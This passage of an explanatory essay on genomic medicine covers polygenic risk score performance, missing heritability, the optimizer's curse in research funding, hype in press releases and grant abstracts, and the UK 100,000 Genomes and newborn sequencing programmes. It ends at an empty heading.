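The consortium had looked only at common variants, those that at least 5% of people carry, so the strong effects might have come from rarer ones. To find out, a British project called UK10K sequenced nearly 10,000 people and published its main results in 2015. Across a wide range of traits, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, it found no sign of uncommon variants with large effects. Its researchers concluded that studies of a few thousand people would turn up few "quick wins". Sturdy treats results like these as ending the hope that GWAS would find variants with a major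 influence on common disease. However, British policy had already begun to shift towards rare diseases and cancer by the end of 2012.

UK10K also found 25 new genetic causes among about 1,000 patients with rare diseases. When its researchers applied the same methods to obesity, autism and schizophrenia, they found nothing that held up until they pooled their autism data with other teams'. The sequencing worked equally well in both groups, so the difference came from the diseases.

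Evolution explains much of that difference. People with a severe genetic disease tend to have fewer children, so natural selection keeps variants with large harmful effects rare. Berkowitz points out that Huntington's disease escapes this selection because its symptoms usually begin after people have had their children. The same explanation fits the strong common variant for macular degeneration that researchers found in 2005, since that disease also comes late in life. Most common illnesses involve a large number of variants that each do very little. NHGRI (2019) reported that by April 2018 researchers had found almost 5,000 common variants that raised the odds of a disease or trait by less than half, and only 111 that more than tripled them.

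### Missing heritability

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers traditionally estimated it by measuring how much more alike close relatives are than distant ones. For height, it is about 80%. The variants found in early genome-wide studies explained only a small part of that, and geneticists began calling the rest "missing heritability."

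The strict threshold caused most of the gap. In 2010 a team that included the geneticist Peter Visscher considered all the variants together, not just those that passed. It checked whether unrelated people who shared slightly more of their DNA were also slightly closer in height. By this measure, common variants accounted for about 45% of the variation. Each of the undetected variants had too weak an effect to pass the threshold alone. A later study of 5.4 million people identified 12,111 variants that together explain about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry.

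Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, have come closest to settling the question. They used the full genomes of 347,630 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and covered 34 traits and diseases. On average the genomes captured about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with common variants accounting for 68 percentage points and rarer ones for 20. Researchers can detect these effects without knowing which variants produce them, and the variants they could identify explained only 31% of the common part and 11% of the rare part. Everyone in the study had European ancestry, and for most of the diseases the estimates for rare variants were too imprecise to use.

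The family estimates may have been too high, because relatives share homes, habits and incomes as well as genes. The blog post *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, from The Infinitesimal, compares three methods designed to avoid this problem and finds that all three put average heritability near 30%. On this view, much of the missing heritability never existed. Wainschtein and colleagues' average from DNA was 28%, so the two sides differ mainly about the family figure. If either is right, around 70% of the variation between people in the average trait comes from something other than the genetic effects that a score can add up.

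### The arithmetic of prediction

A polygenic score adds up the small effects of a person's many variants, giving more weight to the stronger ones. The score could be useful even though no single variant is, depending on how well it separates people who will fall ill from those who will not.

In both groups the scores form a bell curve with the same spread, and the curve for future patients sits slightly to the right. Studies usually report this gap as an odds ratio per standard deviation, the factor by which the odds of disease rise with each standard deviation increase in score. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations. For an odds ratio of 1.5, typical of these scores, the gap is 0.41 standard deviations.

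If doctors flag the people at highest risk and accept flagging 5% of those who will stay healthy, the cut-off lies 1.64 standard deviations above the healthy average and 1.24 above the patients' average. Only 11% of a bell curve lies more than 1.24 standard deviations above its average, so the test catches 11% of future patients. To catch half of them, the cut-off would have to fall on the patients' average, which would require an odds ratio of about 5.

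| Odds ratio per standard deviation | Gap between the averages | Future patients caught when 5% of healthy people are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 11% |
| 1.73 | 0.55 | 14% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 29% |
| 5.2 | 1.64 | 50% |
| 12 | 2.49 | 80% |

The test's positive results are also mostly false alarms. In a group of 1,000 people, of whom 100 will develop the disease, the test flags 11 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. So 11 of the 56 people flagged will develop the disease, a positive predictive value of about 20%.

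*Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* (Hingorani, Gratton and colleagues, 2023) reports this calculation for 926 published scores covering 310 diseases. The median score detected 11% of future patients at the 5% cut-off, and the middle half of the scores detected between 8% and 18%. The figure for coronary artery disease was 12%. About 5% of 50-year-olds will develop that disease within ten years, so screening at that age would produce about eight false alarms for every correct one. For breast cancer at age 40, the ratio was more than thirty to one.

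People in the top 2.5% of scores for heart disease have ten-year odds of 1 to 7 of developing it, against an average of 1 to 19. Their risk is about two and a half times the average, the same multiple that Collins gave his hypothetical patient John. But this group contains only 7% of the people who will develop the disease. Most cases occur among the large majority whose scores are near average.

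These weak scores can still produce impressive-sounding figures. Researchers often report that the odds of disease are three times as high in the fifth of people with the highest scores as in the fifth with the lowest. Hingorani (2025), in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, calculates that this ratio would be 2,284 for a score good enough to catch 80% of future patients.

### Could better scores fix this?

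Larger studies have improved the scores slowly. A heart disease score from 2018 had an odds ratio of 1.49. Its 2023 successor, based on more than 269,000 patients and over a million controls, reached 1.73, which its developers called a significant improvement. Hingorani calculated that the share of future patients identified rose from 11% with the older score to 14% with the newer one.

Heritability also limits how well a genetic score can predict disease. Wainschtein and colleagues estimated from DNA that the heritability of type 2 diabetes is about 40%, one of the higher figures among the diseases they studied. For a disease with that heritability that affects a tenth of the population, the standard model implies that even a perfect score, with every variant found and correctly weighted, would identify only about a third of future patients at the same cut-off. That would be three times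 as many as today's typical score identifies, but still far too few for a good screening test.

Defenders answer that nobody should use a score alone. *Precision Medicine—Are We There Yet?*, a 2024 review, argues that variants with modest effects can add up to a risk that doctors can act on, especially when they also consider family history and other clinical facts. *Molecular mastery*, a review from December 2025, says scores identify high-risk people whom ordinary risk calculators miss, though it concedes that researchers are still validating the scores for routine care. Scores are also cheap, one sample serves for many diseases, and a doctor could calculate them decades before blood pressure or cholesterol readings show a risk. Companies already sell scores to consumers, and some sell them for choosing between embryos.

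Hingorani and colleagues tested the claim about combined models using two published heart disease studies. In one, a standard set of risk factors caught 60% of people who later had a heart attack, a stroke or a related illness, and flagged 24% of those who did not. Adding a polygenic score changed these figures to 61% and 23%. Doctors would have to genotype about 5,900 people to prevent one extra case, assuming that everyone above the cut-off took a statin. In the second study, the number was about 8,900. In a British pilot of 836 people, paid for by a company that develops polygenic scores, the score moved 5% of participants above the threshold for statins and 5% below it.

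Breast screening is the other common proposal. Women with high scores could start mammograms at 40 instead of 50. One British modelling study estimated that this would prevent about 102 deaths a year, after testing more than four million women. Lowering the starting age to 48 for everyone would prevent a similar number without genetic tests.

These results count heavily against using the scores to screen whole populations for heart disease or breast cancer, but they don't rule out every narrower use. Cholesterol alone would fail the same 5% test, but doctors measure it because they can lower it cheaply and so prevent heart attacks. Prostate cancer is probably the defenders' best case. In the British BARCODE1 trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, researchers offered scans and biopsies to men whose scores were in the top tenth. They found cancer in 40% of the 468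 men who accepted. Just over half of those cancers were serious enough to need treatment, and the usual British tests would have missed most of that group. But the trial had no comparison group of men with average scores, and biopsies find many cancers in older men whatever their genes. It therefore can't show that choosing men by score saves lives, which is the question of clinical utility.

### From gene to treatment

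Poor prediction would have mattered less if the variants had led quickly to new drugs. Even a variant with a weak effect can help a drug maker if it reliably points to a molecule worth targeting. But a genome-wide study identifies a location in the genome, and researchers need several more steps to get from there to a drug target.

To turn a genetic association into a drug, researchers first have to find the right variant. Neighbouring variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so the one identified in a study may only be near the one that matters. Researchers then have to find the gene it affects. In Wainschtein and colleagues' data, variants in the parts of genes that code for proteins accounted for only about 17% of the heritability. Many of the others probably change when, where or how strongly a gene is active, and that gene may not be the nearest one. *Whole-genome sequencing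 analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, published in 2026, reports that nobody has yet identified the variant or the gene responsible at most of the locations found in genome-wide studies. After that, researchers have to learn whether a drug should raise or lower the gene's activity, and in which tissue.

Gene therapy replaces a faulty gene with a working copy. This suits a disease with one cause, but as Berkowitz points out, a disease with thousands of small causes has no single gene to replace.

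Even clear biological findings rarely become treatments. In *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) followed 101 papers published in six leading journals between 1979 and 1983, each of which stated plainly that its finding held promise for treating or preventing disease. By 2002, researchers had published at least one randomised trial for 27 of the findings, and 19 had at least one trial with a favourable result. Regulators had licensed five, and doctors were using only one widely.

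Only about 5% of the promising findings had led to a licensed treatment after roughly twenty years. Few of these findings came from genomics, and medicine's tools have improved since, but anyone forecasting new treatments in 2000 could have used a base rate like this. Collins's 2003 forecast of gene-based drugs by 2020 allowed seventeen years for a process that most promising findings had not completed in twenty.

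Genetics has nonetheless made drug development more efficient. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) compared drug programmes whose target had a known genetic link to the disease with programmes that lacked one. Only about 10% of all programmes that enter human trials end in approval. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it, and the advantage was larger when the evidence came from single-gene diseases, where researchers are surest which gene is responsible.

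The size of a variant's effect made little difference to these odds. A drug can change a gene's activity much more than a variant usually does. Statins lower cholesterol substantially, for example, although common variants in the gene for the enzyme they block alter it only a little. A genome-wide study can therefore be valuable to a drug company even if it is nearly useless for predicting a patient's risk. The comparison is observational, and companies may choose genetically supported targets partly because they already understand those diseases better. Even taken at face value, it implies that about three in four of the supported programmes fail, not counting those that end before a first human trial.

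## Why promises run ahead of evidence

So many genomic forecasts failed because most common variants have weak effects. That doesn't explain why people kept making such forecasts, or why funders kept paying for the work after earlier promises had failed. One reason is that it can be sensible to pay for work that will probably fail.

### Long shots

Suppose a drug project has a 5% chance of earning $2 billion and otherwise earns nothing. Projects like this return $100 million on average, so one that costs $40 million is well worth backing, even though anyone who says "it will work" will be wrong 19 times in 20.

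Real cancer drugs have a similar profile. Lo (2021), a financial economist at MIT, estimates in *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?* that a typical one costs about $200 million to develop, takes ten years and has a 5% chance of success, with a payoff of $12.3 billion if it succeeds. The average return is 11.9% a year. When Lo offers students this deal without naming the payoff, usually none accept. *Funding Long Shots*, a paper on financing such projects, says they are getting harder to fund even through hedge funds and venture capital. Promoters are therefore strongly tempted to talk about the payoff and leave out the odds.

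Failed projects alone don't show that a research director overpromised. If ten independent projects each have a 5% chance of success, all ten will fail about 60% of the time (0.95^10), so a director with ten failures may have been honest and competent throughout. At those odds, the chance of an unbroken run of failures doesn't fall below 5% until the 59th project. Ten failures would be strong evidence against a claim that each project had an even chance, because all ten would then fail only about once in a thousand times. To judge the director, we need to know what odds they gave.

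A funder who backs enough long shots can honestly promise that some will succeed. Lo calculates that a fund with 150 such projects would have a 98% chance of at least three successes, enough to repay lenders who had financed the entire $30 billion cost. That assumes the projects succeed or fail independently. If their outcomes have a correlation of 10%, the chance falls to 89%. At 40% it is 56%, and at 80% it is 23%.

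Projects based on the same scientific idea tend to fail together, and Lo says drug companies crowd around the same ideas. Genomic medicine had this problem too, because its forecasts for many common diseases all relied on finding genes with sizeable effects. Studying many diseases did not guarantee strong predictions for some of them, because the forecasts were largely one bet. Rare diseases are closer to independent bets because each has its own cause. Lo co-founded the company BridgeBio on that principle.

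Large pooled funds are still mostly a proposal. *The Health of Nations Fund* (Cho, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which Lo co-wrote, simulates a $12.5 billion fund, but its working example is a $108 million fund that holds about a dozen companies.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Funders can end up with inflated forecasts even when every applicant is honest. Suppose ten projects are each worth $100 million. Each applicant's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors have a standard deviation of $40 million. The funder can afford one project and picks the one with the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high.

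The highest of the ten estimates will average $162 million, about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. It will be too low only if all ten are too low, a 1 in 1,024 chance. The overshoot grows with the number of applicants.

| Equal projects to choose from | Average overshoot, in standard deviations | Average winning estimate when each project is worth $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100 million |
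| 2 | 0.56 | $122 million |
| 3 | 0.85 | $134 million |
| 5 | 1.16 | $146 million |
| 10 | 1.54 | $162 million |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the project that is really best. The best project's estimate is right on average, and that project is worth at least as much as the winner. So, on average, the winning estimate is at least as high as the winner's true value.

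The overshoot shrinks when the projects differ in true value, because the best one is then more likely to be chosen on merit. With three projects whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) explained that a simulation error had made the overshoot look much smaller than it is.

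Shared errors also reduce the overshoot. If every applicant relies on the same mistaken assumption, all the estimates are wrong by a similar amount, and choosing the highest adds little further error. The funder is no better off, since every option is overvalued. Genomics had both problems. The belief in strong common variants was a shared error, and the early genome-wide studies reported only the variants that passed a strict threshold, which favoured those whose effects had been exaggerated by chance. For this reason, the Wellcome Trust consortium warned that its own figures were probably too high.

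Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and adjusting it towards what similar projects have usually been worth. If true values vary as much as the errors do, the estimate should move halfway, from $162 million to $131 million. In the example, the projects all have the same true value, so it should move all the way to $100 million. As Ben-Haim points out, the difficulty is knowing which value to adjust towards. Drug developers can use the approval rate of past programmes, but a wholly new technology may have no good comparison, which makes expectations about it the hardest to correct.

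The correction is also little known. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a paper its author co-wrote on much the same problem, published a year after Smith and Winkler's. Other researchers have cited that co-written paper three times in twenty years.

### Odds that funders can't check

Applicants find it harder to stay honest when the funder can't check the odds they give. Suppose two applicants propose the same project, which has a 5% chance of earning $2 billion. One says 5% and the other says 15%. If the funder believes both, it will value the projects at $100 million and $300 million and give the money to the second applicant.

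Suppose the funder then learns that applicants typically overstate their odds threefold, and starts dividing every figure by three. The confident applicant's 15% becomes the correct 5%, but the candid applicant's 5% becomes 1.7%. At those odds the project appears to be worth $33 million, less than its $40 million cost, so the funder turns down a good project, and candid applicants now have to exaggerate for the funder to judge their odds correctly.

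An applicant's track record does little to reveal exaggeration. If an applicant claims that each project has a 15% chance of success when the real chance is 5%, ten failures in a row are only about three times as likely at the real figure (60%) as at the claimed one (20%). Few people will ever run ten projects anyway if each takes ten years.

Funders can protect themselves better by paying in stages and asking for evidence at each one, or by requiring applicants to risk their own money. These methods work best when a project produces informative results early and the promise is specific enough to test.

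Vogt, Hofmann and Getz (2016), in *Personalized medicine*, looked at a promise that was hard to test. The biologist Leroy Hood and colleagues at the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle had said they would eventually produce a measure of wellness to replace definitions they called vague. Vogt and colleagues found little published evidence for this, so they examined one of the institute's patents, because a patent has to describe a concrete method.

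The method compares the levels of many molecules in a person's blood with those in a healthy reference group. An expert chooses that group, partly by whether its members feel well, so the measure would depend on the kind of judgement it was supposed to replace. One patent doesn't show what the institute might have developed later, and Vogt and colleagues concede that some of its wording about experts is standard legal language. But outsiders had to read a patent to learn how the promise was meant to work, and few funders or patients would do that.

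### How promises become requirements

A promise is difficult to withdraw once people have acted on it. Van Lente (2000) traces this process in the chapter "Forceful Futures: From Promise to Requirement". Someone makes a broad promise that attracts interest. Funders, companies and regulators then turn it into specific tasks, which the people who made the promise have to carry out. Everyone judges progress against the agreed milestones. If the results are good, the promise grows and attracts more support. If they are poor, its backers qualify it, explain the delay or give it up, and the cycle begins again.

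The $1,000 genome went through these steps once NHGRI made Collins's forecast a formal target, which gave engineers a number to work towards. Nobody could write a comparable specification for curing diabetes. The technical promises therefore became enforceable requirements, while the medical ones remained vague enough to survive repeated delays.

Van Lente's work belongs to the sociology of expectations, a field that studies how forecasts affect the decisions people make now. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that many ventures depend on promises for momentum, especially while they still need investors' money and their product has not yet shown any practical value. Scholars in the field call expectations "performative", meaning that they help to bring about what they describe. Nerlich (2017) explains on a University of Nottingham blog that a picture of the future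 leads people to act in the present, for example by investing, and their actions bring that future closer.

Belief in a technology can attract funding for a laboratory, but it can't strengthen a genetic variant's weak effect. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) criticises Gartner's hype cycle as too linear, because technologies keep changing as people use them.

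### Can hype be useful?

*Personalised Medicine and the Economy of Biotechnological Promise* (Sturdy, 2017) makes the best case for tolerating bold promises. Without them, Sturdy argues, scientists would not devote their careers to research and society would not pay for it. Because research is uncertain, many promises will fail and some discoveries will be ones nobody promised. Allowing only realistic promises would probably also shut out unexpected advances. Sturdy thinks people can separate hype from legitimate promise for certain only in hindsight, when it is too late to be useful, and would rather ask which resources a promise attracts and whom it benefits.

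Promises also help people work together. Researchers, companies and regulators who expect the same future can divide the work before any of them has proof. Joly and Le Renard (2021), who studied genetics and nuclear energy, likewise describe promises as a way to coordinate expectations. The genome project's centres, for example, organised years of work around a sequence that did not yet exist.

Some people even defend exaggeration. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in the 1960s that people often start worthwhile projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, then find ways around them once committed. He called this the Hiding Hand. It surely happens, but the cases that come to mind are mostly the ones that ended well, because people who underestimated the difficulties and failed are less likely to have their stories told.

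These arguments support promises much better than they support hype. The drug project at the start of this section is worth $100 million at its true odds, so an honest promise is enough to justify the $40 million. Exaggeration could help only if funders would otherwise refuse a good bet, as Lo's students do. Even then, the money may be diverted from a project whose backers gave honest odds.

Sturdy is also only partly right about hindsight. People need it to learn whether a promise comes true, but they can check at the time whether the speaker has grounds for making it. When Collins forecast gene-based drugs by 2020, for instance, anyone could have checked how rarely earlier promising findings had become treatments.

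Sturdy worries mainly that promises steer research towards what companies can sell. In the 1970s, governments began to demand clearer public benefits from science and increasingly measured them by new products and industrial growth. Biotechnology companies grew up in the same period and raised money on the prospect of profits many years away. Universities and researchers took out patents, partly because patents helped persuade investors. By the 1990s, advocates of genomics were promising profitable drugs, better prevention and cheaper health care all at once.

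The three promises had different results. Genomics has contributed to many new drugs, particularly for cancer and for immune and inflammatory conditions. Many of these drugs suit only a small group of patients, so companies have generally charged high prices, and the promised savings did not follow. Genetic tests could also have shown which patients should avoid an older drug or take a different dose, but manufacturers had little interest in shrinking the market for their own products. Sturdy concludes that public funders should spend more on research that benefits patients but does not produce a profit.

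The evidence for the commercial argument is mixed. Sturdy accepts that doctors held back from using genetic tests for older drugs partly because nobody had good evidence that the tests helped, and the pooled trials of warfarin, described earlier, found no benefit. Weak biology is also enough to explain much of the disappointment over prevention. The commercial argument is more convincing for questions that nobody has studied, such as new uses for off-patent drugs, since no company stands to gain much from the answer. Sturdy doesn't estimate how much useful research was lost.

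### Results that arrive late

A promise brings in money and attention immediately, but the evidence that would test it may take ten or twenty years to arrive. At the 10% a year that Lo uses as the drug industry's cost of capital, a penalty that is sure to come in fifteen years counts for only about a quarter as much as the same penalty today, and the penalty for a failed promise is usually far from certain.

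People who make promises about a technology have often left their position by the time the results come in. Clinton had less than seven months left in office when he spoke of cures "in coming years". Venter stepped down as president of Celera less than four years after its launch. Collins did revisit his forecasts, but he chose which ones to evaluate.

People can also delay bad news. Fernandez, Stein and Lo point out in *Commercializing Biomedical Research Through Securitization Techniques* (2012) that in a small company with one or two drugs, everyone's job depends on continuing development, so the work tends to go on until the money runs out. A large fund could drop a failing drug and move the money elsewhere. They were arguing for such funds, but the incentive they describe is real.

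Slow results also make it harder for honest forecasters to improve. If each forecast takes fifteen years to resolve, a scientist has two or three chances in a career to check whether events they gave a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Intermediate milestones help when they track the outcome being forecast. The falling cost of sequencing was a frequent source of good news in genomics, but it was little evidence of whether medical advances would follow.

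When the failure does become plain, much of the harm falls on other people. *A Sociology of Expectations* reports that failed expectations in clinical biotechnology have in some cases severely damaged the credibility of whole professions and institutions. A scientist who exaggerates gets the whole grant but suffers only a small part of that damage. The rest falls on careful colleagues, who will find it harder to be believed when they next apply for funding.

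## Promises to the public and its funders

Taxpayers usually hear about research only after several people have rewritten it. A scientist describes the work in a grant application and later in a journal paper. A press office turns the paper into a press release, reporters turn the release into news, and politicians sometimes build a policy on the result. Researchers have studied the wording at most of these steps, though mainly for health research in general and less often for genomics.

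### Grant applications and papers

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined the abstracts of 901,717 projects that the US National Institutes of Health and related agencies funded between 1985 and 2020. They identified adjectives whose frequency had changed, and a linguist and a biomedical researcher read each one in context. They counted an adjective as promotional if, in more than 30% of its uses, they could delete it or replace it with a neutral word without losing information.

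Of the 139 promotional adjectives identified, 130 had become more common. "Novel" gained the most uses, while "groundbreaking", "incredible" and "stellar" did not appear in 1985. The share of abstracts with at least one of the 139 words rose from 72% to 97%. Use of the 130 words rose by an average of 1,378%, but many were very rare at first. Overall, an abstract of average length gained about three promotional adjectives.

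Three extra adjectives don't make an abstract misleading, since an applicant can truthfully call a method novel. The NIH also tells reviewers to score "innovation" and "significance", so applicants use some of these words to address the agency's criteria. Millar and colleagues could not tell whether promotional wording helps to win funding, because their data included only abstracts from successful applications.

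Biomedical researchers spend an estimated 20 to 34 days drafting each grant application, and *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* suggests that they may reuse its promotional phrases when they write up the results for journals. Millar and colleagues cite an earlier count of abstracts in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. It found that positive words such as "unprecedented" became almost nine times as common between 1974 and 2014, and negative words about 2.6 times as common.

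### Press releases and news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed, to find out who exaggerates. They looked for advice that was firmer than the paper's, correlations presented as causes (as when "wine is associated with cancer" becomes "wine increases cancer risk"), and results from animals or cells applied to people.

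| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News exaggerated when the release was | News exaggerated when the release was not | Releases that got coverage: exaggerated, not exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmer advice | 85 of 213 (40%) | 58% | 17% | 59%, 52% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 60 of 182 (33%) | 81% | 18% | 57%, 50% |
| Animal or cell result applied to people | 38 of 105 (36%) | 86% | 10% | 50%, 43% |

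These figures imply that between about 70% and 86% of the exaggerated news stories followed a press release that already contained the exaggeration. Most of the measured exaggeration therefore enters after peer review and before journalists are involved. The scientists share responsibility, because they approve their universities' releases.

The percentages apply only to releases where that kind of exaggeration could occur, a restriction that Sumner and colleagues' abstract omits. Exaggerated advice appeared in 85 of the 462 releases, or 18%, but *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, an analysis of medical news in a German doctors' journal, repeats the 40% as if it covered all university press releases. The German analysis also cites a later study by Sumner's group that found lower rates in releases from scientific journals, 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims.

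Sumner and colleagues used the journal paper as their standard of accuracy, so a press release or news story that faithfully repeated a paper's overstated findings counted as accurate. The best-known study of genetics news, published in 2004 by Caulfield and a colleague, Bubela, has the same problem. They compared 627 newspaper articles from four countries with the 111 papers they reported on. According to BioNews' *No evidence of media genohype*, they found no exaggerated claims in 63% of the articles and moderate to high exaggeration in only 11%. But they also noticed that both the papers and the articles tended to stress benefits and play down risks, and suggested that scientists might be subtly hyping their own discoveries. An article that accurately reported a candidate-gene paper would have passed their test even if the gene had no effect on the disease.

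Newspapers also mislead through their choice of studies. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, found that newspapers covered 13.1% of the studies that first reported a link with a disease and 2.4% of follow-up studies. Outside lifestyle research, they covered only 45 of 3,718 follow-ups. A reader who learned of a new link would rarely have heard if later studies failed to confirm it.

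Coverage of genomics has also put more weight on medical uses over time. *Scientific clickbait* (Morosoli, Colodro-Conde and colleagues, 2024) traced online articles about 3,555 genome-wide association papers between 2005 and 2018. About 23% of the papers received coverage. Mentions of practical application grew over the period, while ethical issues rarely came up. Meanwhile, researchers were learning how weak the effects of most common variants are. The growing attention to applications was not necessarily exaggeration, however, since some were real, particularly in the search for drug targets.

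### Does exaggeration win coverage?

Press officers might exaggerate because they expect more news stories. Sumner and colleagues found that exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to get coverage in all three comparisons. The differences were not statistically significant, but the data were also consistent with an advantage of twenty points or more, so the study doesn't show that exaggeration has no effect on coverage.

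The same group then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices sent in 312 draft releases before publication. For some, chosen at random, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect, or both. For the others, they suggested only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could reject any suggestion.

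The press releases led to 2,257 news stories. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had tried to correct the claims in the release, compared with 52% when they had not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often the main claims in the text matched the evidence. News outlets covered 55% of the releases in both groups.

The effect was small partly because the press offices had already become more careful. About 82% of the main claims in the uncorrected releases matched the evidence, compared with 91% in the corrected ones. That also weakens the finding about coverage, since two groups of nearly identical releases should attract similar coverage whether or not caution reduces it. Adams and colleagues also compared releases by their final content, regardless of randomly assigned group, and found a much larger difference in headlines. Headlines matched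 the evidence 60% of the time after a matching release and 32% after one that did not match. Coverage was again similar, at 58% and 60%. This comparison is not randomized, and press offices that choose careful wording may differ in other ways. Caution probably reduces coverage only a little, but the trial is not strong evidence for this.

Publicity about exaggeration in press releases may have helped reduce it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases about correlational research overstated the findings in 2014, compared with 13% in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues' paper attracted wide attention. The samples were small, and the drop could have other causes. Exaggeration in the news did not fall significantly.

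### The 100,000 Genomes Project

Governments pass scientists' promises on to voters, as Clinton and Blair did at the June 2000 announcement. In December 2012, under the headline *DNA tests to revolutionise fight against cancer and help 100,000 NHS patients*, the British Prime Minister's Office announced that the National Health Service would sequence the whole genomes of up to 100,000 patients over three to five years. David Cameron, the prime minister, who had lost a son with a genetic condition, relaunched the project with £300 million in August 2014. NHS England's announcement, *UK to lead the world in the fight against cancer*, said that the research "will transform how diseases are diagnosed and treated". Computer Weekly's *Cameron announces £300m big data human genome database project* gave 2017 as the deadline.

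At the start of 2017, the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project had sequenced just over 17,000 genomes and analysed far fewer (Samuel and Farsides, *The UK's 100,000 Genomes Project*, 2017). Its target was 100,000 genomes from about 70,000 patients. In 2016, Samuel and Farsides had interviewed 20 people who worked for or with Genomics England, the government-owned company running the project.

The interviewees mostly blamed the timetable. Collecting samples through a busy health service was harder than sequencing them. Nurses and doctors had to recruit patients on top of their normal work, and some cancer doctors preferred to enrol patients in their own trials. Hospitals also routinely stored tumour samples in a way that damaged the DNA, so laboratories had to change how they handled tissue. One interviewee called the announcement bold but said that, for delivery, it "just makes it impossible to do".

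Other interviewees, and sometimes the same ones, thought the unrealistic deadline had helped. One said that earlier attempts to reform hospital pathology had failed and that this one was working, possibly because it moved too fast for the system to have "worked out its defence". This is some of the best direct evidence that an inflated promise can be useful, but Genomics England had suggested the interviewees, and they had reason to think well of their work. There was also no similar project with a realistic deadline for comparison.

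The 100,000 Genomes Project sequenced its 100,000th genome in December 2018, about a year late. Its central aim was to make sequencing routine in the health service, and it has partly succeeded. Digital Health's *Major genomics data study hits recruitment milestone* (2026) reports that doctors in England can now request whole-genome sequencing for patients with certain rare diseases and cancers. The project's promise to "transform" diagnosis and treatment is too vague to check.

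### Sequencing every newborn

Genomics England is running the Generation Study, which will sequence 100,000 newborns and look for more than 200 rare, treatable conditions. In 2025, shortly before the government published a ten-year plan for the health service, the health secretary, Wes Streeting, said that genomics offered a chance to "leapfrog disease". BBC News ran the headline *NHS plans to DNA test all babies to assess disease risk*, and Healthcare Management's *Every baby in UK set to have DNA mapped* reported that £650 million for genomics would support the plan to sequence all newborns.

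The published plan was more cautious. It described universal sequencing at birth as a "longer-term ambition" that the study would inform, as quoted in BioNews' *NHS ten year plan includes ambition to offer genome sequencing*. Genomics England's *Baby with rare eye cancer diagnosed and receiving lifechanging treatment earlier* likewise describes the ambition as "subject to" the study's evidence. But the PHG Foundation, a health policy group, wrote in *Personalised health* that the plan seemed to assume the studies would have positive findings.

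By March 2026 the study had recruited 52,000 participants and was ahead of schedule, according to Digital Health. Of 36,000 results, 128 showed a possible condition. Some families have already benefited. The baby with eye cancer, for example, started treatment earlier because of the test.

The numbers are lower than the study's registration implies. ISRCTN's *The Generation Study* (2023) estimates that about 3,000 babies a year in England, or roughly 1 in 180, are born with one of some 200 treatable conditions. At that rate, about 200 of 36,000 babies should be affected, more than the 128 flagged, and follow-up tests will probably clear some of those. The estimate may be too high, the test may miss cases, or families with sick babies may be less likely to take part.

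An independent evaluation, UCL's *Generation Study Process and Impact Evaluation* (2025), counted 65 suspected conditions, 26 of them confirmed, among the first 18,533 babies. The other 39 may include false alarms and cases still awaiting follow-up, so the test's positive predictive value is uncertain.

Clinical utility is harder to establish. Babies with confirmed conditions had about a quarter as many hospital admissions as babies diagnosed with similar conditions in the usual way. But UCL had hospital records for only 19 of the confirmed babies. Screening also finds children whose illness would have been mild or might never have appeared, and experts told UCL that the penetrance of many of the conditions is poorly understood. These children would be admitted less often even if the early diagnosis had done nothing for them.

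UCL puts the cost at £1,208 per baby, or £963 without the cost of recruiting people to a research study. For the roughly 550,000 babies born in England each year, the lower figure comes to about £530 million a year, close to the whole £650 million announced for genomics. Sequencing accounts for 58% of the current cost, so the total may well fall. Recruitment should finish in early 2027, but UCL won't complete its final analysis until March 2028. The government wants universal sequencing by 2035, so it has time to wait for the results.

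This plan is easy to confuse with a separate announcement that the Department of Health and Social Care made in July 2026, headlined *Every baby in England to get life-saving genetic test from birth* (2026). The text described a heel-prick test for one disease, spinal muscular atrophy, as part of an evaluation. Some laboratories were due to start in October 2026 and the remaining six a year later, and the department was still seeking investment to pay for the expansion. The department did not need to exaggerate in the headline, because early treatment for this disease can make an enormous difference.

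NHS England is now making new promises about genomic medicine. Bone (2026) reports in *Genomic medicine pilot programmes to start from 'early 2027', says NHS England* that the pilots will include heart disease and drug-response testing, which Collins had expected to be standard practice by 2020.

### Hype and public trust

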